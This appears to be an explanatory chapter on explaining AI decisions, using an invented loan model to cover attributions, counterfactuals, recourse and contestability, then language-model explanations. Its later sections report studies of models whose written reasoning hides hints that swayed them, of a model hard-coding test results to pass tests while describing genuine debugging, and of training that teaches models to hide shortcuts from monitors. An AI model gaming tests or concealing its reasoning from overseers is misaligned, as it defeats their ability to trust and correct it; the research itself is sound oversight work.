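These defences make deception harder but not impossible. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model even when the public can see its predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. Auditors therefore need other evidence too. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, race or gender alone determined the outcome, so counting real decisions by group would have exposed the rule.

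### An impossibility theorem

An accurate and stable attribution may still not tell an applicant what to change. For a large class of methods and models, a negative share for debt is not reliable evidence that paying off some debt would help, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows by proof.

Suppose two networks treat income and time in the job exactly as the formula does, but add different amounts for debt:

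| Debt (thousand euros) | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Network B | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Against a baseline debt of €8,000, the applicant's €12,000 debt has an attribution of −0.4 under both networks. Paying off €1,000 would raise the score by 0.1 under network A but lower it by 0.1 under network B, and nobody can tell from the −0.4 which network the lender uses.

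The theorem generalises this example. It covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the shares sum to the output minus its average over the baseline, and linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. There are two further assumptions:

1. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. In the example, €8,000 lies outside the range from €11,000 to €13,000.
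2. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "more debt lowers the score" and "more debt raises it". Its sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour that it guarantees for every such model, and its specificity is the corresponding guarantee for the first. Then

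specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing achieves the same, since a coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures. A rule that guarantees 0.8 on one can guarantee no more than 0.2 on the other. The proof works because the shares depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the applicant. Changing the model there can produce any share without affecting its behaviour near the applicant.

The theorem does not cover the lender's formula, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. It also does not show that attributions usually fail, because a guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP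 and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the same problem arises even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but it also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input in question and running the model again. Harder questions take more runs. They estimate that testing whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity, takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

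People also misread attributions as facts about the world. Suppose debts rise every December, and the network uses the month of application to correct for this. The month alone is unrelated to repayment, but it affects the score and so gets a share. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all credit such inputs. The attribution is faithful to the network, but the lender would be wrong to conclude that December applicants are riskier. An odd-looking share also doesn't prove that a decision was mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME can at most reveal that the model errs somewhere among inputs similar to the applicant's.

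### Checks before relying on an attribution

Published ratings of methods are only a starting point. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated methods for explainable AI (XAI) from 1 to 5. LIME got 1 for stability and SHAP got 4. SHAP also got the top score for identifying the inputs that influence the output, though only when computed exactly. These ratings are the researchers' judgements of the literature, reached by revising a chatbot's first estimates. They do not measure how a method performs on a particular lender's network.

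Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist, which asks for the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs, the random seeds and the results of tests. For the lender's network, the following checks cover most of the failures described above:

1. Write down the question, the output (score or probability) and the baseline. Repeat the attribution with a second reasonable baseline. If the main reason changes, the letter must name the comparison.
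2. For SHAP, confirm that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group. This catches errors in the computation but not a badly chosen baseline.
3. Run the method ten times with different random seeds. If debt comes first in six runs and income in four, draw more samples, and do not name a main reason until the order settles.
4. Randomise the network's weights and repeat the attribution. If it hardly changes, find out why before using it.
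5. Train a test copy of the network on records in which an invented code determines who repays. Confirm that the copy uses the code, then see whether the method ranks it first. Sarpong and Commey describe a test of this kind for text, and value it because the tester knows the right answer.
6. Change the inputs with the largest shares, keeping the application realistic, and run the network again. If the score hardly moves, do not tell the applicant that those inputs decided the case.
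7. Compare real decisions across groups, and change only the sensitive input in real applications where the model uses one. An outside auditor should do this even if every attribution looks harmless.

If a lender's network fails the third or sixth check, the lender cannot reliably give the main reason for a decision. The lender can still report what happens when it changes a particular input, or use a readable model to make the decision instead.

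## Showing a person what would change the decision, or prove it wrong

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which different inputs would have led to a different decision. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might be told that they would have got it with an income of €50,000 instead of €40,000.

### Searching for the nearest approval

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally.

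Their method turns training around. Training holds the records fixed and adjusts the weights, while the search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's inputs. It looks for the altered inputs x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered inputs x′, y′ is the output the person wants (zero for the loan score), and d is the distance between x′ and the real inputs x. λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the lender keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′.

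The distance needs a common scale for euros and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. To find it for income, the lender measures how far each past borrower's income lies from the median income and takes the median of those gaps. Suppose it is €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and two years for time in the job.

| Change that leads to approval | Distance | Distance if the MAD of debt were €8,000 |
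|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 / 10 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Debt from 12 to 6 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |
| Years in job from 1 to 4 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula and the applicant are the same in both columns, but the nearest counterfactual changes income in one and debt in the other. Ordinary squared distance without scaling would give another answer, with €670 more income, €1,120 less debt and 2.2 more years in the job. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences tends to give counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

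Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With unscaled squared distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the MAD formula, it left the earlier grades unchanged. The network would have predicted an average first-year grade for one student if their exam score had been 34.9 instead of 18.3.

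Even with an agreed distance, many counterfactuals can be true. The loan applicant could also have got approval with an income of €45,000 and a debt of €9,000. In a neural network, searches that start from different random points may end at different answers. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. For example, an income of €50,000 is sufficient for approval but not necessary, since the applicant could pay off debt instead.

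### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

Suppose the applicant reads that an income of €50,000 would have been enough, and takes a new job that pays that much. Time in the job falls to zero, so the score is −2.0 + 3.0 − 1.2 + 0 = −0.2, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that everything except income stayed the same. The applicant would have to earn about €53,300 in the new job, or stay in it for a year, to reach a score of zero.

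*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that following a counterfactual generally produces the inputs it describes only if the inputs a person changes don't affect the others. Ignoring such effects can also make the advice too demanding. In the paper's example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, so the nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

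Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the nearest inputs:

min over actions A: cost(A), such that the model approves the inputs that result from A

To predict the resulting inputs, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on the others. In the example, savings = 0.3 × salary + u, where u covers whatever is particular to this person. The prediction takes three steps:

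1. Find u from the person's real figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, 85,000.
3. Recalculate savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The equations also help separate inputs that people cannot change, such as race, from those they can change only indirectly. For example, people cannot directly raise their credit score, but it may rise when their savings do.

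On German credit records, the older approach advised a 32-year-old man to wait six years. Karimi and colleagues' method advised him to apply a year later for a smaller loan, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the older advice took on average 39% more effort than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on a measure of effort the researchers chose and on causal equations they fitted to the data by regression, so they illustrate the method but do not establish how much effort real applicants would save.

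A change of employer does not fit this method well, because one action alters both income and time in the job. Karimi and colleagues mention this case but leave it for later work. A lender whose model has few inputs can avoid the problem by listing realistic actions, such as getting a rise, changing employer or paying off a loan, and running the model with all the input changes each action would cause.

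The greater difficulty is that people rarely know the true causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without that model. It also describes a method that finds recourse with high probability from a causal graph, which shows what affects what but not by how much.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists other assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that a change affects only the decision at hand and that the model stays stable over time. But a parent who earns more to get the loan may lose a housing benefit, and the lender may retrain its model while the applicant is still paying off the €6,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise, by contract, to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a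 fixed period. This would move the risk of a changed model from the applicant to the lender, which seems fair when the applicant has spent a year following the lender's advice.

### The moral case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse supports two parts of a good life, trust and the ability to pursue plans over time. They describe it as a good that benefits people across many possible situations, not only the one that arises. Someone who gets a loan today, for example, can plan more confidently if a later refusal would not be final.

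*From Explanation to Recommendation* treats recourse as recommending rather than explaining. It takes its ethical standards from the capability approach, which focuses on the valuable things a person has a real chance to do or be. As Huang and Grote describe the argument, the recommendations must therefore be achievable and varied enough to suit people with different means. For example, an applicant who cares for a relative may be unable to work longer hours but able to sell a car and pay off debt.

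Recommendations also steer people. Huang and Grote report the worry that a lender may paternalistically push applicants towards financial or educational choices. They add that recourse puts the burden of change on the applicant, which is misleading if the decision was wrong.

### Accepting a decision or disputing it

The assumption behind recourse is that the refusal was correct. For Freiesleben and colleagues, this means that the applicant would not have repaid, and good recourse changes both the decision and whether the applicant would repay. Paying off €6,000 of debt may change both, but hiding the debt in a brother's name changes only the decision.

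Contestability starts from the possibility that the refusal was a mistake. An applicant whose debt the lender recorded wrongly should not have to earn €10,000 more to make up for the error. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. For them, the information must show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, though overturning the decision may take more evidence.

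Changing a decision and proving it wrong often require different counterfactuals. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about things they can change, while one complaining of discrimination needs to know about race, sex or age, which they mostly cannot change. A lender also has little to lose by advising applicants to pay off debt, but may face a lawsuit if it helps them prove discrimination.

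### Why a strange explanation does not prove the decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, though asking for more money should hardly make someone a safer borrower. The example is extreme because the researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow without limit. The tree classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

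Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal was not necessarily wrong, even if the intuition behind the complaint is correct. They first distinguish two kinds of mistake. A lender misjudges the outcome if it refuses an applicant who would have repaid. It misjudges the odds if it refuses an applicant whose true chance of repayment, given the true inputs, is above its threshold. Suppose 35 of every 100 people with the applicant's inputs repay, and the threshold is higher than 35%. A lender that refuses all 100 judges the odds correctly but misjudges 35 outcomes.

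Their proof about counterfactuals relies on the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If that holds for two people and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about one of them, but that may not be the person who complains. Suppose the true chance of repayment equals a single input x between 0 and 1, so the lender should approve people above 0.5. A bad model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses someone at 0.20 and approves someone at 0.26. Both should be refused, so if the person at 0.20 complains, they have found a real error, but the error is the approval of the person at 0.26.

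We can conclude even less from LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case. Suppose the bad model's estimate is 2 − 2x for anyone above 0.5. Around 0.6, LIME's formula would correctly show that a higher x lowers the estimate, although a higher x really makes repayment more likely. The model estimates 80% for someone at 0.6, whose true chance is 60%, and correctly approves that person and everyone with a similar x. The conflict over the effect of x shows that the estimates are inaccurate, but not that any decision near 0.6 is wrong.

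The Anchors method looks for conditions, such as "debt above €10,000 and income below €50,000", under which the model almost always makes the same decision. An applicant might object that people with a permanent contract should get the loan. If that rule is correct and enough of the cases near the applicant satisfy both it and the anchor, the model must be wrong about some of them. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the correct rule covers only neighbours of the person who got the decision. If it also covered that person, the decision would be wrong, but they could see this from the rule and the decision alone.

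Given these results, explanations still have a role, but a smaller one. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error near a person's case is weak evidence for reversing the decision. But a refused applicant who would have been accepted if they had asked for 38 more surely has reason enough to request a review.

### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision: wrong inputs, conflicting decisions from equally sound models, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

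**Wrong inputs.** Suppose the applicant owes €5,000, but the lender's records still include a €7,000 car loan that the applicant has paid off. With the correct debt, the score is −2.0 + 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = +0.1, and the lender approves the loan. An applicant who contests the refusal on this ground assumes that the model decides correctly when given the right inputs, which the lender can hardly deny while it still uses the model. The correction must also be large enough to change the decision. If the real debt were €8,000, the score would be −0.2 and the lender would still refuse.

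Wachter and colleagues expect counterfactuals to help people find such errors, because a counterfactual identifies the few records that mattered. An applicant who owes €5,000 will notice the mistake if she reads "with a debt of €6,000, you would have got the loan", but not if she reads only about her income. Huang and Grote make this point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her ratio of debt to income. They think the bank should ask her to confirm its records. That is clearly the better method for a model with three inputs. With thousands of inputs, the lender should show the records and indicate which ones could have changed the result.

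**Predictive multiplicity.** Equally accurate models, such as those in a Rashomon set, can disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender retrains its neural network ten times and changes only choices such as the random starting weights. All ten versions are equally sound, but four approve the applicant and six refuse. If approval is correct, six are wrong, and if refusal is correct, four are wrong. At least four in ten are therefore wrong in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version:

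chance that a randomly drawn model decides wrongly ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The lender estimates this lower bound as min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded inputs contain no errors.
- The lender's own model is a random draw from the same selection process as the others, with the same data and required performance.
- The comparison models are independent random draws from that process.

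The result also loses its force if the lender has a good reason to think its own model better than the others.

The 0.4 describes random draws of the model, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If the applicant's true chance of repayment is below 50%, the refusal matches the more likely outcome, even though four in ten retrained models would have approved. Ten models also give only a rough estimate, since the true share that would approve could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If all ten had refused, the estimated bound would be zero, but they might still share a mistake from their common training records.

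Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report such disagreement to applicants. They propose that the lender draw the comparison models at random, without regard to the applicant's inputs. This would also prevent the lender from choosing ten models that agree with its decision. The theorem does not determine how much disagreement should reverse a refusal. A split of four to six at least justifies having a loan officer examine the application, because a different random start could easily have produced an approval.

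Evidence that a system did not use can overrule its decision. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history that the detection software was not given. Similarly, the loan applicant may have €30,000 in savings, which the formula does not include. Suppose 35% of borrowers with the applicant's income, debt and time in the job repaid, but 80% of those who also had savings larger than their debts did. The refusal then reflected the correct odds for the formula's three inputs, but it was wrong given the applicant's savings.

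Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender has the best possible model for each set of inputs. Their proof works for a threshold of 50%, like the lender's. At other thresholds, the guarantee applies to the total cost of mistakes, weighted to match the threshold, not their number.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to argue that they matter and a loan officer has to judge how much. Applicants will mention only what helps them, so the officer should ask for documents and check for related debts. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of evidence most important where the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

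### Discrimination and exceptions

This evidence all concerns whether the lender judged the applicant's chances correctly. Huang and Grote add a moral ground for contesting a decision. A rejected job applicant who would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, has a basis for demanding a review, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview. The complaint concerns one person, so an employer cannot dismiss it by showing that the model performs equally well across groups.

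Failing to find such a counterfactual does not prove that the model is free of discrimination. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, the same network made predictions for five students. The counterfactuals for both black students included becoming white, while those for the three white students did not involve changing race. A model may also respond only to a combination of characteristics, so that changing an applicant's race or sex alone makes no difference but changing both secures the interview. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test, and even then the model may discriminate through a stand-in such as a postcode.

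The same counterfactual can be useful to one person but not to another. Suppose a better personality test result would have got both Kyle Behm and another candidate the job. Behm had work reports showing that his bipolar disorder had not affected his performance. A candidate whose work had suffered would have a weaker case against the rejection.

A model can also be accurate overall and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" to work out which medical evidence to bring, although it does not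 prove the prediction wrong. To do so, he must know enough about iron and his own illness to see the connection, and many patients would not.

### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

When many counterfactuals are true, whoever selects them can hide the awkward ones. The lender with the outdated debt record could mention only income, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote cite, call this "explanation hacking". They propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote object that this isn't enough, because a person should be able to contest a rejection if a different race would have changed the result, even if race wasn't the main reason.

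One proposal is to let people submit a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly recommend "what-if" access to the model for a limited set of inputs chosen by the person. An applicant with five attempts on a larger model might enter the correct debt, change the sex, change the postcode, change both together, and use the last attempt to follow up on the results. Huang and Grote describe two strategies, which are to test the most plausible suspicions first or to spread the attempts over different kinds of input. Neither strategy guarantees that the person will find an error, and there may not be one.

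The limit helps protect the training data and makes the model harder to copy. The lender could also return only "approve" or "refuse", which reveals less than a probability but still shows whether the correct debt would have changed the decision.

People also need to know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life except which part of it is causing the pain. They therefore build on Vredenburgh's suggestion of expert helpers and propose case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes. Case workers cost money, and people who are already well off may be better at using what they learn to game the system. But a case worker who sees dozens of refusals may notice that the same paid-off car loans keep turning up in the records, which no single applicant could discover.

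## Explaining what a language model did

Attributions and counterfactuals explain a score that a model computes from a fixed list of inputs. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. Suppose the invented lender adds a language model assistant that answers applicants' questions, reads their documents and looks up their credit records. The three-feature formula still decides who gets a loan.

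SHAP needs a number to divide among the inputs. The lender could use the probability of one token, but a reply of 150 tokens has 150 probabilities, and none represents the claim the applicant wants explained. Removing words from a message to see what changes also leaves broken sentences.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to apply to language models, since anyone can change a sentence in the input and run the model again. But models usually pick tokens partly at random, so one different reply is weak evidence that the change caused it. If the assistant recommends a manual check in 16 of 20 runs with a certain sentence and in 6 of 20 without it, the difference is 50 percentage points, give or take 27. Someone also has to work out which sentence to change.

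People also want different things explained. Someone who asks about an answer may want evidence that it is true, or may want to know what led the model to give it. A refusal may come from a filter outside the model, from missing knowledge, or from training to decline such requests. When the assistant takes a series of actions, each one changes what it reads next, so explaining the outcome requires finding the step that determined it.

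### The model's own account

Asking a language model to explain what it did is the easiest method, but its reply is more generated text, and nothing ensures that the reply describes the earlier computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another found its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

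Asking the model to check its own work is not much better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed models their own solutions in a separate conversation and asked them to pick out illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but also in 40 questions where they had not.

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for explaining the answer, because the model generates the answer from it. But it can leave out things that influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer. The cues changed the models' answers, and the written reasoning justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

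Researchers have since turned this into a standard hint test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test in 2025, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that training the models on whether their final answers were right raised the rate at first, but it soon leveled off.

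Young tested 12 models whose weights are public and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The wording of the hint mattered a great deal.

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's data mark this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
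| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning was more likely to show the influence of hints that involved breaking a rule than the influence of social pressure. So the reasoning of the lender's assistant is less likely to show that a loan officer's opinion swayed it than that it used a stolen file.

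These percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. One method of judging the reasoning gave 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, and another gave 98.9% for the same transcripts. A provider that advertises "90% faithful reasoning" should therefore publish the hints and the judging method it used.

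Many providers hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, so users often see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of them. In 55.4%, only the reasoning mentioned it, and in 11.8%, neither did.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can leave only so much out of its written reasoning. It can copy an answer from a tag without mentioning it. But suppose the hint is that the right option is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A. The remainder is 3, so the hint points to D. A model that cannot do this sum in a single pass through its layers has to write out the working, where a reader can see it.

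Their experiments covered only Google's Gemini models. In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated them on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model they chose 60 science questions that it could usually answer, and then computed

excess silent following = share of hinted answers given without mentioning the hint − share of the same answers given with no hint

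With simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points, and most models were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always disclosed doing so.

The result is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models ignored a complex hint because they couldn't work it out or because they were less inclined to use it once they had to reason openly. Which hints are complex also differs between models. Writing out its reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy at decoding hints based on long multiplication by at most 12 points, so this model can do most of that work without writing anything. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 44 to 56 points.

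Another kind of test deletes or corrupts steps in a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had models judge film reviews that contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Removing a step changed the answer in only 28% to 35% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5 the figure was at least 66% on every task in the study, and 100% on one-word reviews, which require hardly any reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and also finds that the reasoning's influence on the answer depends on how hard the task is.

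Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. The answer may depend on every written step even though the reasoning omits a hint that shaped those steps. The reasoning may also mention a hint while its other steps have no effect on the answer.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

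x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, each a (zero or more) is the strength of that pattern in this text, and b is a constant. Training looks for patterns that minimise

squared error of the sum + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The second term keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. If adding another feature at strength 2 would cut the squared error by 0.5, doing so lowers the total only when λ is below 0.25. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it, for example, as "Texas". The label is a human judgement and may miss part of what the feature does.

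An attribution graph traces how a model's features affect each other and the output. Lindsey and colleagues built one for Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculation in a model's layers. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

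A graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers checked the graph by changing the real model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, the real model's output was "Sacramento".

The same method can explain some refusals. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had no record of such a person. Features for "can't answer" were active by default in conversations with users, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport. It also made a similar mistake without this intervention. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write, because recognising his name had weakened the features that would have made it decline.

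In another case, the graph contradicted the written reasoning. The text looked like an ordinary derivation, but the model had worked backwards from a suggested answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. Their graphs contain error terms that nobody can interpret. They caution that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

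The early graphs also left out why a model attends to one part of a text and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that it had copied the letter B. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to explain why the model attended to that option. They found "correct answer" features on the text of option B that drew the model's attention, and they could change its choice by moving those features to another option. They still have to work out by hand why the model did not attend to other positions.

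The lender cannot use any of this if it rents its assistant from a provider that keeps the weights secret. Even the provider could not have specialists trace every disputed answer.

### Logs and citations

Logs are much easier to produce. The assistant's log might show that it opened an application at 10:02, found a debt of €12,000 in the credit register, read a note from the loan officer, ran the formula and drafted a refusal. If the applicant had already paid off part of that debt, a reader of the log can see that the outdated figure came from the register. But they can't tell from the log whether the officer's note affected the wording of the letter, or why the assistant never asked about savings.

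A good log can show what a model's reasoning leaves out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that has to repair faulty code and gets a reward when the code passes visible tests. The model may write a table of the expected test results into the program while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug, but anyone who reads the submitted code can see the table.

Logs matter more for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, because their reasoning tends to omit information they find while working. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, for instance on a vote to resettle Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or in a document, such as an email chain, that a tool returned. Among answers that followed the preference, every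 model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer less often when the information came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

If the lender has kept everything the assistant read, it can restart the run just before the officer's note, remove the note and see whether the letter changes. The lender has to repeat this many times, as with any counterfactual test on a language model, and keep the model version and settings the same. It can then use the log to find causes that it could not identify by reading the log alone.

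Similarly, a reader can check whether a cited source exists and supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on it. The model may have produced the claim from its training and found a matching source afterwards. It may also depart from a source it appears to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that had to represent source documents faithfully. When GPT-4o failed, it most often discussed the document's structure in its reasoning without mentioning that it had overridden the content. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model often assessed whether the content was safe instead of doing the task.

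A source that supports an answer is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the answer is true. But citations are a poor explanation when a user suspects bias, because a model can cite accurate sources selectively.

### Penalising what a model writes

A company that finds awkward statements in its model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to make them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of doing this from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly, and how often it mentioned them.

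Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, so a manager who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly reported a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

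The run was not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run.

A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by changing its behaviour or by changing only the text, and the training rewards both equally. Suppose the lender lets its assistant rank applications for manual review, and penalises every explanation that mentions a postcode. The assistant may stop using postcodes, or it may keep using them and write about income. The explanations would look equally acceptable in both cases, because the lender would have trained away the mentions of postcodes that could have revealed the difference.

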